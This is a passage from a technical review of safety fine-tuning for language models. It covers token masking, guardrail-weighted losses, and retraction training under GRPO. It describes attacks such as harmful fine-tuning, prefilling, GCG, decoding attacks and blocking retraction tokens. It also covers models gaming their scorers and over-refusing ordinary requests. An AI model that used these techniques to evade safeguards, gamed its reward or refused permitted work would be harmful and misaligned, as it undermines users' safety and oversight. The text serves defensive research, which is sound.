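The test mixed 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 harmful ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture, attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on 87.0% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. Masking a random 10% of tokens reduced the success rate to 82.7%, and an earlier method that discards whole examples reduced it to 73.9%. Masking the highest-scoring tokens reduced it to 54.5%, and a refined version that repeatedly adds the most suspicious examples to the harmful model's training data reduced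 it to 43.6%.

These rates may be too high, because Li and colleagues identified refusals by searching for keywords. One of their models answered a question about lacing food with drugs by saying "Oh no, little one!" and suggesting a game, which a keyword search could count as a successful attack. When a language model rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, the average fell from 4.18 to 2.72 with masking and 2.09 with the refined version. The model was still much less safe than it should be, perhaps because some harmful tokens fell outside the top 10% and stayed in the loss.

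The effect of masking depends heavily on which tokens are masked. Masking the first five tokens of every answer made the model safer but worse at ordinary tasks, since some answers give the solution in their first words. The quality of the harmful reference model also matters. GPT-4o compared masked and ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and judged the masked version safer about 70% of the time when the reference model had been trained on 1,300 harmful examples. With 500 examples the figure was 44%, so masking did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Two rounds of refinement raised the figure to about 74%.

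*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a guardrail model, a classifier for unsafe text, to score the answer as it unfolds. After each chunk of the answer, the guardrail gives one logit to the word "safe" and another to "unsafe". The STAR score turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{a_{\text{safe}}}}{e^{a_{\text{safe}}} + e^{a_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The loss for each token in the chunk is then

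$$\mathcal{L}_t = s\,\big(-\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big) + (1 - s)\,\lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{original}}\big)$$

The last factor, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original safety-trained model, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalises that shift. The model imitates safe chunks as usual, while in unsafe chunks the loss pulls it back towards its original behaviour. This approach is called dynamic safety shaping.

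The divergence term does more than a mask. Suppose the original model gave "man" a probability of 0.2, and training on other examples has raised it to 0.3. A mask on "man" doesn't counter the increase, but the divergence term pulls the probability back towards 0.2. It also resists any fall below 0.2, so the method mainly preserves the original model's safety and can't be relied on to improve it.

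The hardest test used only harmful examples to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which cut the share of safe answers to AdvBench requests from 90.2% to 3.3%. Discarding every example that the guardrail flagged kept the share at 79.2%, and dynamic safety shaping kept it at 89.4%. Qi and colleagues' protection against harmful fine-tuning, which holds only the first few tokens close to the original model, kept it at 51.5%.

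Scoring partial answers also makes the method harder to fool. When the researchers added a reassuring ending to every harmful answer, the guardrail missed 34% of the examples instead of 3%, and the model trained on the examples that remained after discarding was safe only 14.8% of the time. The STAR score is already low before the reassuring ending begins, so the harmful part still gets little weight.

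*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's confidence in the words it uses to refuse also fell steadily as it learnt from data that included harmful examples. The paper identified 50 such tokens, among them "I", "cannot" and "but", which a safety-trained model favours when it receives harmful requests. Raising their logits by 5 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising random tokens had almost no effect. The paper proposes holding the probabilities of these tokens near their original values during fine-tuning and leaving the other tokens largely free.

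### Masked and unmasked training on the same text

The cleanest way to measure a mask's effect is to train on the same text with and without it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 1B, a small open model whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its training data. They continued its general training on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. They trained one version on all of this text with the ordinary loss. In another, they masked the sentences that a classifier rated as possibly or definitely toxic, and in a third, they applied the unlikelihood loss to the definitely toxic ones. They also trained a control model without any of the Reddit text.

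The version with the ordinary loss wrote much more toxic text than the others when it continued 2,000 test prompts. Masking prevented this, and the masked model still learnt from the text it read. A simple classifier separated toxic from harmless comments more accurately with the masked model's internal activations than with those of the control or the model trained on everything. But the control wrote the least toxic text, so masking did not make the model less toxic than it would have been without the Reddit data.

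The unlikelihood model predicted harmless Reddit text less well than the masked model did. Its perplexity (higher is worse) was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the masked model, probably because lowering the probability of toxic Reddit sentences also lowered the probability of harmless ones in a similar style.

Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, ran a similar comparison outside safety, on agents that analyse satellite data by writing code and calling software tools. Here a violation is a faulty action, such as code that crashes or breaks a rule of the task. Two versions of the agent learnt from 1,200 recorded attempts at 12 tasks, one with the faulty actions masked and one without masking. All the attempts eventually succeeded, but they could include errors and recoveries. Both versions read the error messages that followed the faulty actions. A third version learnt from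 1,200 error-free demonstrations of the same tasks.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 176 new tasks. The error rate is the share of the agent's actions that produced an error.

| Training | Error rate, 4B | Error rate, 8B | Tasks solved, 4B | Tasks solved, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 53.1% | 31.8% | 19.3% |
| Error-free demonstrations | 57.4% | 57.8% | 33.5% | 35.2% |
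| Errors and recoveries, unmasked | 36.9% | 23.7% | 37.5% | 44.9% |
| Errors and recoveries, masked | 31.6% | 18.0% | 41.5% | 46.6% |

The mask lowered the error rate by 5.3 points in the smaller model and 5.7 in the larger one. The masked and unmasked versions learnt from the same recordings, so the mask is the likely cause. The gain in solved tasks was small, at about seven for the smaller model and three for the larger. Even without a mask, including errors and recoveries in the data lowered the error rate much more, by 20.5 and 34.1 points compared with error-free demonstrations. Agents trained only on the error-free demonstrations made more errors than the untrained models.

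The masked agents made fewer errors than the untrained ones, but this does not show that masking alone can push violations below their original level. The masked agents also learnt from thousands of correct actions, which compete with the faulty ones in similar situations. The error rate also counts repeated mistakes, so an agent that recovers after one failed command has a lower rate than one that fails five times in a row, even if both are equally likely to make the first mistake. Part of the improvement therefore belongs to $p_c$ in the formula.

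Masking stops the supervised data from teaching a violation, but it doesn't directly discourage one that the model already tends to produce. Ouyang and colleagues reduced errors much further by then training the 4B agent trained on masked data with reinforcement learning. Rewarding only correct final results cut its error rate from 31.6% to 10.3%, and their full method, which also deducted points for errors, cut it to 6.1%.

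## How does reinforcement learning penalise a model for repeating a known violation?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the violations itself, so training can directly make them less likely. The strength of this effect depends on the reward. Sel and colleagues base the reward on the critic's assessment of the finished answer, using five rules.

| What the model writes | Reward |
|---|---|
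| An answer with no violation and no retraction | +1.0 |
| A violation that it retracts, then a safe, coherent and useful continuation | +1.0 |
| A violation that it retracts, then an unsafe, incoherent or useless continuation | −0.2 |
| Harmless text that it retracts | −0.5 |
| A violation that it leaves in place | −1.0 |

A model could avoid violations by refusing every request, and a refusal would seem to earn the full +1. Sel and colleagues partly prevent this by instructing the critic to mark refusals of normal questions the same way as violations.

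The rewards also determine how readily a model should retract. Suppose it has written a sentence that the critic would call a violation with probability $q$, and that the model's corrections always succeed. Retracting the sentence earns $q - 0.5(1-q)$ on average, and leaving it earns $(1-q) - q$, so retracting scores higher when $q$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Training favours whichever habit scores higher, even though the model doesn't do this calculation.

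A violation that the model corrects well earns the same reward as a clean answer. Let $f$ be the share of violations that the model retracts but corrects badly, and $m$ the share that it leaves in place. On average, a violation then earns $1.2f + 2m$ less than a clean answer. With $f$ at 10% and $m$ at 20%, the difference is 0.52. If training reduces them to 5% and 1%, the difference falls to 0.08. Sel and colleagues write that the reward encourages the model to avoid states that lead to violations. However, this encouragement weakens as the model gets better at correcting itself, and it would disappear if the model corrected every violation well.

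### From the reward to the model's probabilities

Sel and colleagues train the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = -J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

where $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the average reward of the model's rollouts and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised loss on the retraction examples. GRPO handles the first term by converting each reward into an advantage $A$. In a simple version of the update, each token that the model sampled changes the logits at its position by

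$$\Delta a_i = A\,(t_i - p_i)$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token. Suppose the model samples "man", to which it gave a probability of 0.2, in a rollout with an advantage of −1.73. The logit of "man" falls by 1.38 and that of "person" rises by 0.87. One deliberately large step of this size would cut the probability of "man" from 20% to about 3%. (Real steps are much smaller, partly because GRPO averages over all the tokens and rollouts.)

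If "man" has a probability of 0.01, sampling it would lower its logit by 1.71, whereas replacing it in the supervised data would lower the logit by only 0.01. But the model would sample the word at that point only once in a hundred attempts, so the average drop is about 0.017 per attempt, not much larger than under replacement. The main advantage of reinforcement learning is that it penalises violations in the situations the model gets into, including ones the developers never thought to put in the data.

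GRPO also limits how far it moves a token's probability on one batch of rollouts. If a token has a negative advantage, GRPO stops lowering its probability once it has dropped by a set fraction, often 20%. A larger penalty can make the probability reach that limit sooner, but can't lower it further.

The supervised term does not depend on how rollouts compare, so it still works when every rollout in a group has failed. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that half of the groups of eight rollouts were entirely unsafe when they trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful requests. GRPO gets no learning signal from such groups, or from entirely clean ones.

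Chen and colleagues added a supervised loss on safe reference answers to the training of Qwen3-8B, which raised the share of safe rollouts on harmful requests from 24.3% to 49.7%. The average safety error fell from 5.2% to 2.4%, but needless refusals rose from 10.2% to 14.4%. The supervised loss had a weight of 1, ten times the weight Sel and colleagues used. The reference answers were also safe from the first word, while the retraction examples begin after a violation. The result supports keeping a supervised term during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how well a weight of 0.1 works.

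### Two ways to add the penalty

Sel and colleagues give no formula or coefficient for the extra penalty on known patterns, whether it acts through the reward or directly on the probability of the violating text. So the formulas here are reconstructions of what they may have meant.

The simplest penalty in the reward would be

$$R'(\tau) = R_{\text{final}}(\tau) - \kappa\,K(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the rollout, $R_{\text{final}}$ is the reward from the five rules, $K(\tau)$ is 1 if the rollout repeats a known pattern and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa$ is the size of the penalty. With $\kappa = 1$, a rollout that leaves a known violation in place gets a reward of −2.

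It is unclear whether $K$ should also be 1 when the model repeats a known violation and then retracts it. Sel and colleagues write that the critic looks for known patterns that the model regenerates "instead of correctly backtracking", which suggests that a retraction avoids the penalty. But their next sentence mentions only that the model reproduces the violation, which would include cases where it then retracts it.

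If a retraction avoids the penalty, a clean answer and a corrected violation still earn +1 each. The penalty then mainly encourages retraction. With $\kappa = 1$, retracting a doubtful sentence raises the expected reward once the chance that it is a violation exceeds 33%, compared with 43% without the penalty. If the penalty also applies to retracted violations, correcting a known violation earns 0 and a clean answer earns +1. Only this version gives the model a reason to avoid a known violation that it can reliably correct.

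A direct penalty would add a term to the loss instead. One candidate is the unlikelihood loss, applied to the tokens of the known violations:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} - \frac{\mu}{N}\sum_{v}\sum_{t} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(v_t \mid c, v_{<t})\big)$$

Here $v$ is a known violation, $c$ is the text before it, $N$ is the total number of tokens in the violations and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another candidate adds $\mu \log \pi_\theta(v \mid c)$, the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, also known as gradient ascent. Once a violation is rare, this reversed loss pushes against it much harder than the unlikelihood loss does. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the unlikelihood loss pushes the logit down with a strength of 0.01 and the reversed loss with a strength of 0.99, both before weighting. The reversed loss also continues to push the logit down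 however small the probability becomes.

The penalty also needs to work token by token. If each token in a ten-token violation has a probability of 50%, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.1%. An unlikelihood loss on the whole sequence would then be close to zero, even though the model has a 50% chance of starting the violation and of continuing it at each step.

Sel and colleagues also mention adding constraints to the GRPO update. A constraint would set a maximum rate $d$ for known violations and adjust the penalty to meet it:

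$$\eta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \eta + \alpha(\bar{K} - d)\big)$$

where $\bar{K}$ is the share of recent rollouts that repeat a known pattern, $\eta$ is the current weight of the penalty and $\alpha$ sets how fast it changes. The weight rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once it does better. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses this approach to train robot-control models, since a fixed penalty depends on a weight that somebody has to choose by hand and can still leave a high-scoring but unsafe attempt in favour. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar algorithm for language models called SAFETY-GRPO.

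### What happens to a larger penalty inside GRPO

GRPO compares the rewards of the rollouts in a group before it updates the model, and this comparison can weaken a penalty or shift it onto answers it was not meant for. Suppose the model writes five answers to one request, one for each rule, and the violation left in place is a known pattern. The table shows the advantages when that violation receives the usual reward of −1, and when an extra penalty lowers its reward to −2 or −5.

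| Rollout | Reward | Advantage, violation at −1 | Advantage, violation at −2 | Advantage, violation at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answer | 1 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Successful correction | 1 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Failed correction | −0.2 | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| Needless retraction | −0.5 | −0.69 | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Known violation left in place | −1, −2 or −5 | −1.31 | −1.67 | −1.92 |

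Doubling the penalty for the violation from −1 to −2 strengthens the push against it by only 28%. It also cuts the push against needless retractions by more than half and nearly eliminates the push against failed corrections. At a penalty of −5, needless retractions and failed corrections both have positive advantages, so training makes them more likely. The push against the violation is still not much stronger, because a single bad rollout in a group of five cannot have an advantage below −2, however low its reward.

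In GRPO, the larger penalty lowers the group's mean reward, so the other errors look better by comparison. It also increases the standard deviation, which divides every advantage. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes the second effect in training with several kinds of reward, where the reward with the largest scale can dominate the standard deviation.

The extra penalty has no effect when the group contains only two different rewards. In the earlier example of three clean programs and one with an offensive comment, lowering the offensive program's reward from −1 to −2 leaves the advantages at 0.58 and −1.73, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the gap between the rewards. *GDPO* (2026) makes the same point with the reward pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2), and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, GRPO keeps only the sign of the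 difference between the rewards. Groups with only two different rewards should be common late in training, when most answers are clean and one is not.

This cancellation can undermine attempts to tune a penalty. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave agents an additional reward at each step and varied its coefficient over a tenfold range. At every setting, the advantages reached about 7 to 9 in magnitude, with no trend, and training collapsed. Developers who find a penalty on known patterns too harsh might likewise reduce $\kappa$ and see no change.

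Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. In the group of four, the violation's advantage is then −1.5 at a reward of −1 and −2.25 at a reward of −2, so a larger penalty does lower its advantage. But the lower mean also raises the advantages of the other rollouts. In the group of five, the advantage of the failed correction rises from −0.26 to −0.06 when the violation's reward falls to −2, and to +0.54 at −5.

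*GDPO* standardises each kind of reward separately, adds them together, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch. If developers treated the known-pattern penalty as a separate reward with a weight of 0.25, the sum for the known violation before rescaling would fall from −1.31 to −1.81, and the sum for the failed correction would rise from −0.32 to −0.20. The weight matters again, but too large a weight would still reward failed corrections.

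The extra penalty can also weaken training against violations that the developers haven't listed. Suppose a group contains two clean answers, one new violation and one known violation. Without the extra penalty, both violations have an advantage of −1. If the known violation earns a reward of −2, its advantage falls to −1.35 and the new one's rises to −0.58. In a group of three new violations and one known violation, the new ones would have a positive advantage of 0.58, so training would teach the model to replace the listed violation with unlisted ones.

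### Violations that never appear in a rollout

A penalty in the reward never acts on a violation that the model doesn't write during training, and it acts on a rare one only in the few groups that contain it. Chen and colleagues give the probability that a group of $G$ rollouts contains both safe and unsafe answers as

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the probability of a safe answer. If the model violates a rule in 1% of its answers to a prompt, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain a violation to learn from. At 0.1%, only 0.8% do.

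GRPO already penalises a rare violation heavily when it occurs. A single violation among eight answers has an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for each violation when half the answers are violations. Lambert describes this as a bias of the method, which gives more weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. An additional penalty adds little because the violation seldom appears, so prompts that provoke it more often would probably help more.

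Developers could also apply a direct penalty to their stored list of violations without waiting for the model to write anything, since they have both the violating text and the text before it. However, Sel and colleagues describe both penalties as a response to violations that appear in rollouts, so a direct penalty applied as they describe would also miss violations that don't appear in rollouts.

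### Penalising the violation and rewarding the correction

Rewarding successful corrections also reinforces the violations that precede them, because standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose one rollout contains a violation that the model retracts and corrects, and three others contain violations that it leaves in place. Every token in the corrected rollout has an advantage of 1.73, including the tokens of the violation, so training makes both the violation and the correction more likely.

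Researchers who train agents have dealt with a similar problem by penalising particular tokens. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps a reward for completing the task and penalises the tokens of each forbidden action. It standardises the two signals separately so that the penalty isn't lost among larger differences in task success. It also rewards the model for carrying out required steps. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes the training of a large language model, penalises segments that contain format violations or faulty tool calls. To compensate, it reinforces the unflagged tokens in that rollout more or punishes them less.

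If this were applied to backtracking, "man" could receive a negative advantage while the retraction and the word "person" receive a positive one. The model could then learn to avoid the violation and still be rewarded for correcting it. Sel and colleagues' critic already provides the information needed to do this, because it marks the tokens that make up each violation.

Li and Shi tested their method with Qwen3-4B on tasks that require terminal commands, where a program could detect destructive actions such as deleting files. Agents trained only on task success committed 3.71 violations per attempt, compared with 0.66 for agents trained with the additional signals. The second group also took more productive actions, about 13 per attempt compared with about 4, so it did not reduce violations by doing less. Both groups solved only around a tenth of the tasks, so it is unclear how the penalty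 would affect a more capable agent.

A penalty without a reward for completing the task made the agents stop acting, and task success fell to zero in every run. The equivalent in a chatbot would be refusing every request. Sel and colleagues' rules guard against this by requiring useful text after a correction and treating needless refusals as faults.

### What counts as a repeat

The penalty depends on how developers decide whether a new violation matches a known one. Sel and colleagues assign this decision to the critic, but in their published instructions they only ask the critic to find violations and edit them. They don't give it a list of known violations or ask whether a passage resembles one. A developer would have to add this comparison, and could do so in at least three ways.

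The narrowest test for a repeated violation is to search for the same text. A program can do this with little compute and without error, but it would miss "He is clever and confident" if the stored violation were "He is smart and confident". It would also rarely find a match, because Sel and colleagues inserted each violation into a particular answer to a particular question, and a model is unlikely to write the same long passage word for word in a new answer.

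Matching by category would be too broad. The supervised data cover 18 broad categories, so almost any violation would fall into one that the developers had already addressed. The penalty would then apply to nearly every violation, changing the reward for leaving one in place from −1 to −2. In groups with only two rewards, that would make no difference. The categories also group very different violations together. For example, the data-generation instructions give the label "Toxic, Hate Speech" to a sample violation that assumes a good leader is a man, so matching by category would treat that sentence and a racial slur as the same known pattern.

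Developers could instead ask the critic whether a new violation is of the same kind as a stored one. The answer depends on how broadly the critic defines a kind, as two examples in its instructions show. The critic changes "man" to "person" in a sentence about leaders, and "She often collaborates" to "They often collaborate" in a description of a nurse. The sentences share no wording and assume opposite genders, but both link a job to a gender. A critic looking for gender stereotypes would match them, while one looking for claims that leaders are men would not. The broader definition would extend the penalty to many sentences that were never in the supervised data.

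Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, show how to make such judgements more specific. At OpenAI, they broke a safety policy down into yes-or-no statements about an answer, for example that it "contains a short apology" or uses judgemental language. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and these probabilities entered the reward as

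$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score for helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is mostly the probability that a particular statement is true and $w_i$ is its weight. Mu and colleagues found the weights by fitting them to sample answers with a known ranking. A known pattern could be one more statement, such as "the answer assumes a person's gender from their job", with a negative weight. The penalty would then grow with the critic's confidence instead of switching on at a fixed point. The judgements are only as good as the model that makes them, and average accuracy in this work ranged from 44% with the smallest grader to 94% with the largest.

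Li and Shi use fixed rules, rather than a model's judgement, to check an action and the situation before it, because a model in training can learn to exploit the errors of the model that scores it. Their approach suits actions that a program can recognise, such as deleting a database. A program has no comparable test for sexism or bad medical advice, so a safety penalty on ordinary text will usually need a critic.

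### Penalties based on severity

Sel and colleagues' five rules treat all violations alike, whether the model writes "he" for an unnamed leader or gives instructions for a weapon. The extra penalty depends on whether the developers had seen the violation before, so a minor known violation could be penalised more heavily than a dangerous new one.

OpenAI scaled the penalty by severity when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward for an answer $i$ as

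$$r_i = h_i\,s_i$$

where $h_i$ measures helpfulness and $s_i$ measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A severe or definite violation has a safety score of 0, and a borderline one falls somewhere in between. Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and a refusal that offers useful alternatives scores 0.5 and 1. The detailed answer earns 0.45 and the refusal 0.5, so the model learns to prefer the refusal.

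Multiplying the scores also gives a severe violation the same reward as a perfectly safe but useless answer, which is 0. Sel and colleagues' rules would give the violation −1.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. One learnt mainly when to refuse, and the other learnt from the severity-scaled reward and matching supervised examples. The second model was safer on requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose, and its remaining violations were less severe. The comparison tests the whole approach, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from scaling the penalty.

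### An experiment with and without a penalty

In *Agentic-TTT*, Lu and Kankanhalli (2026) isolated the effect of an explicit penalty, though not in a safety task. They trained an agent to decide, for each question, whether to answer immediately or to train itself briefly on related material first. The agent sometimes attempted impossible actions, such as loading a skill that did not exist. The software rejected these with an error message and let the agent continue, so a rollout with several invalid actions could earn as much reward as one with none. Under Sel and colleagues' rules, a rollout with a retracted violation can likewise earn as much as one with no violation.

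Lu and Kankanhalli added 0.5 to a penalty score for each rejected action, capped the score at 2, and subtracted 0.15 times the score from the reward. One rejected action therefore lowered the reward by 0.075, and four or more lowered it by 0.3. They kept the penalty small so that it would not outweigh the quality of the final answer or discourage useful actions. They also left out the division by the standard deviation to preserve the size of the differences between rewards.

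The penalty raised the share of correct answers from 46.7% to 51.0%, averaged over three training runs. The share of attempts in which the agent used all six permitted actions fell from 21.2% to 13.3%. Both changes were larger than the variation between runs.

This is encouraging for penalising known violations, because even a small deduction changed behaviour that the main reward did not cover. But the software could identify every invalid action with certainty, and the agent made such mistakes often enough during training to learn from them. Lu and Kankanhalli compared only one size of penalty with none, so their experiment doesn't support Sel and colleagues' suggestion to make the penalty "strong".

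## What did the experiments on the combined method find, and what did they not measure?

Sel and colleagues trained five small models from 2024: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion. The supervised data included 300,000 examples with inserted violations, and training took about 800 GPU hours per model. The researchers compared the full method with the original instruction-tuned models, with models given only the BSAFE+ supervised training, and with "plain RL" models, which were the instruction-tuned models after reinforcement learning with a reward that left out the rules on retraction. Some tests also included Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text.

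None of these alternatives differs from the full method only in the penalty on known patterns. The BSAFE+ models come closest, but they lack all three parts of the reinforcement learning stage: practice on their own answers, the reward for good corrections and the penalty. Any difference in results between them and the full method could come from any of these parts.

### Planted violations and the model's own

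Sel and colleagues tested BSAFE with middle filling, a prefilling attack in which the planted text starts helpfully and then turns harmful. In one example from their paper, the question is about the challenges facing public schools, and the planted text blames Islam and breaks off just as it starts to list reasons. A safe model drops the tirade and returns to the question about schools. The judge was told to count an attack as successful if the model gave any harmful information, even if it then refused to give more.

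For the 2026 paper, Sel and colleagues ran this attack on questions from LMSYS, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. They also gave the models harmful LMSYS requests without an attack. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Test and training | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle filling, instruction-tuned | 71% | 75% | 68% | 77% | 81% |
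| Middle filling, plain RL | 67% | 72% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Middle filling, BSAFE+ | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Middle filling, full method | 5% | 3% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Harmful requests, instruction-tuned | 25% | 28% | 24% | 28% | 27% |
| Harmful requests, plain RL | 23% | 24% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| Harmful requests, BSAFE+ | 14% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 16% |
| Harmful requests, full method | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

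Under middle filling, BSAFE+ and the full method both average 4.6%, so the reinforcement learning stage did not improve the average. The attack closely resembles a BSAFE+ training example, which also has a question, a safe opening and an inserted violation. Supervised training on 300,000 of these examples was evidently enough to reach that average.

The effect of a penalty on known patterns could hardly have shown up in this test, because the attacker writes the violation. This sets $p_v$ to 1 in the formula $u = p_v(1 - p_c)$, so only better correction can lower the share of unsafe answers. An effect on how often the model starts a violation can only appear in tests where the model writes the whole answer.

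The harmful requests are such a test, and the full method did far better on them than BSAFE+, averaging 1.6% against 15.2%. Sel and colleagues trained each model only once, because repeating the training would have taken too much computing, and they report no error bars. But the gap is wide and appears in all five models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

They suggest two reasons for this gap. One is that reinforcement learning taught the models to avoid violations as well as correct them. The other is that the short command to delete a number of tokens is easier to learn than copying the whole passage, as BSAFE does. The second can't explain the gap, because BSAFE+ already uses the short command.

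Better correction alone could explain the gap, even if the models didn't learn to avoid violations. If training left $p_v$ at the instruction-tuned average of 26.4%, the BSAFE+ models would have corrected about 42% of their own violations, compared with about 95% of the planted ones. The fully trained models would have corrected about 94% of their own. Reinforcement learning would then have taught the models to correct their own violations about as often as they already corrected planted ones.

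The supervised models might miss their own violations for two reasons. In BSAFE+ data, a harmful passage interrupts an otherwise safe answer, but an answer to a harmful request may be harmful from its first line, with no safe opening to return to. A planted passage may also stand out because the model would not have written it there. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar gap after supervised training with their reset token. Llama reset on two thirds of prefilled answers but hardly ever on plain harmful requests.

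Sel and colleagues also broke down the middle-filling results into ten kinds of harm for three of the fully trained models. The models resisted between 92% and 98% of attacks in every category, with the lowest figures for sexually explicit content and illicit drugs. All thirty figures are even percentages, which suggests about 50 test cases per category. If so, each model failed between one and four times per category, and these differences are too small to show that any category is harder than another.

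### Attacks absent from the training data

Two further attacks test the models on adversarial strings and unusual sampling settings, neither of which appears in the BSAFE+ data. GCG searches for an adversarial string. A decoding attack changes how the software picks tokens, for instance by raising the temperature, until the model gives a harmful answer.

| Attack and benchmark | Instruction-tuned | Plain RL | Circuit Breakers | BSAFE+ | Full method |
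|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 62.6% | 10.7% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 38.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Decoding, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 81.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Decoding, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 51.7% | 12.4% | 5.0% | 3.7% |

BSAFE+ already achieves most of the improvement. HEx-PHI has about 300 requests, so the full method's advantage over BSAFE+ on that benchmark is roughly four requests per attack, which could be chance.

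The four figures in the first column of the results table match, to the decimal, those Qi and colleagues had already published for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model that is not one of the five. The table does not include model names. If the other columns come from Gemma 2 or Llama 3, part of the apparent improvement is a difference between models.

If every column comes from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the version that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on 256 recovery examples, mixed with ordinary instructions, is a better comparison than the untreated model. This fine-tuning lowered the success rate of GCG to 19.0% on AdvBench and 18.4% on HEx-PHI, and of the decoding attack to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct and 11.3% on HEx-PHI. BSAFE+ would then beat this much smaller intervention on three of the four tests and tie on the other.

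The results are encouraging about the method's resistance to new ways of eliciting harmful answers. They are weaker evidence about new kinds of harm, since an unfamiliar string can still elicit a familiar kind of violation. Ordinary GCG also works by making the model begin a harmful answer, and does not specifically stop the model from retracting it.

### Blocking the retraction tokens

One experiment comes close to separating avoidance from correction. Sel and colleagues prevented a fully trained model from writing any token that signals a retraction, and tested it on the harmful LMSYS requests. The figures for the other conditions match those of the 1B Llama, the smallest of the five models.

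| Version of the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 24% |
| Plain RL | 22% |
| BSAFE+ | 14% |
| Full method | 1% |
| Full method, no retraction in the middle of an answer | 7% |
| Full method, no retraction at all | 18% |

The full method lowered the violation rate by 23 points. Blocking retraction raised it again by 17, which left it six points lower than the instruction-tuned model's rate and four points lower than plain RL's. The simplest reading is that the trained model still starts violations about three quarters as often as before, and that most of the gain comes from retracting them. The reward rules would encourage this, since a well-corrected violation gets the same reward as a clean answer.

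This result is discouraging for the penalty on known patterns. Any reduction it caused in how often the model writes violations would have to be within those six points, along with the effects of the rest of the training. Some of the six may come from the supervised stage. Blocking the retraction tokens in a BSAFE+ model would have shown how much, but Sel and colleagues didn't report that test. With only 100 test requests, a difference between 24% and 18% would also arise by chance fairly often.

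The 18% could also be partly a result of the blocking itself, because the model learnt to write with retraction available and never had it blocked in training. Blocking makes no difference until the point where the model would have retracted. After that, the model has to continue from text it would otherwise have deleted. For example, it might begin "Sure, here's how to" and normally retract before giving any harmful detail. With retraction blocked, it may continue into a full set of instructions, as it might after a prefilling attack. The test then counts a harmful answer where the unblocked model would have written only a bad opening.

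So 18% may overstate how often the model writes a serious violation when it is free to retract. The penalty for needless retractions should limit this by discouraging the model from retracting harmless openings, but how much is unknown. Researchers could find out without blocking anything, by keeping the model's raw output and checking what it wrote before each retraction.

The result for the middle of an answer is harder to interpret, because it's unclear from the description where the middle begins and ends. Retractions elsewhere in the answer were enough to reduce the rate from 18% to 7%. Many of these may come near the start, which would fit requests that are harmful from the outset, but some could come at the end of a finished answer.

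When Zhang and colleagues made the reset token extremely unlikely in their trained Llama model, more than half of the improvement remained, compared with about a quarter for Sel and colleagues' model. Preference training may explain some of this, because it trained the model directly against unsafe continuations. But the two experiments used different models, requests and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

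It matters in practice whether a model avoids violations or retracts them. Both groups assume that an attacker can't write the retraction tokens or change their probability. A company can enforce this when it runs the model on its own servers. But someone who downloads the model can block the tokens, as in the experiment, or show the text that the software would have deleted. Avoidance would still protect against this tampering, because the model would be less likely to write the harmful text.

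### Later work

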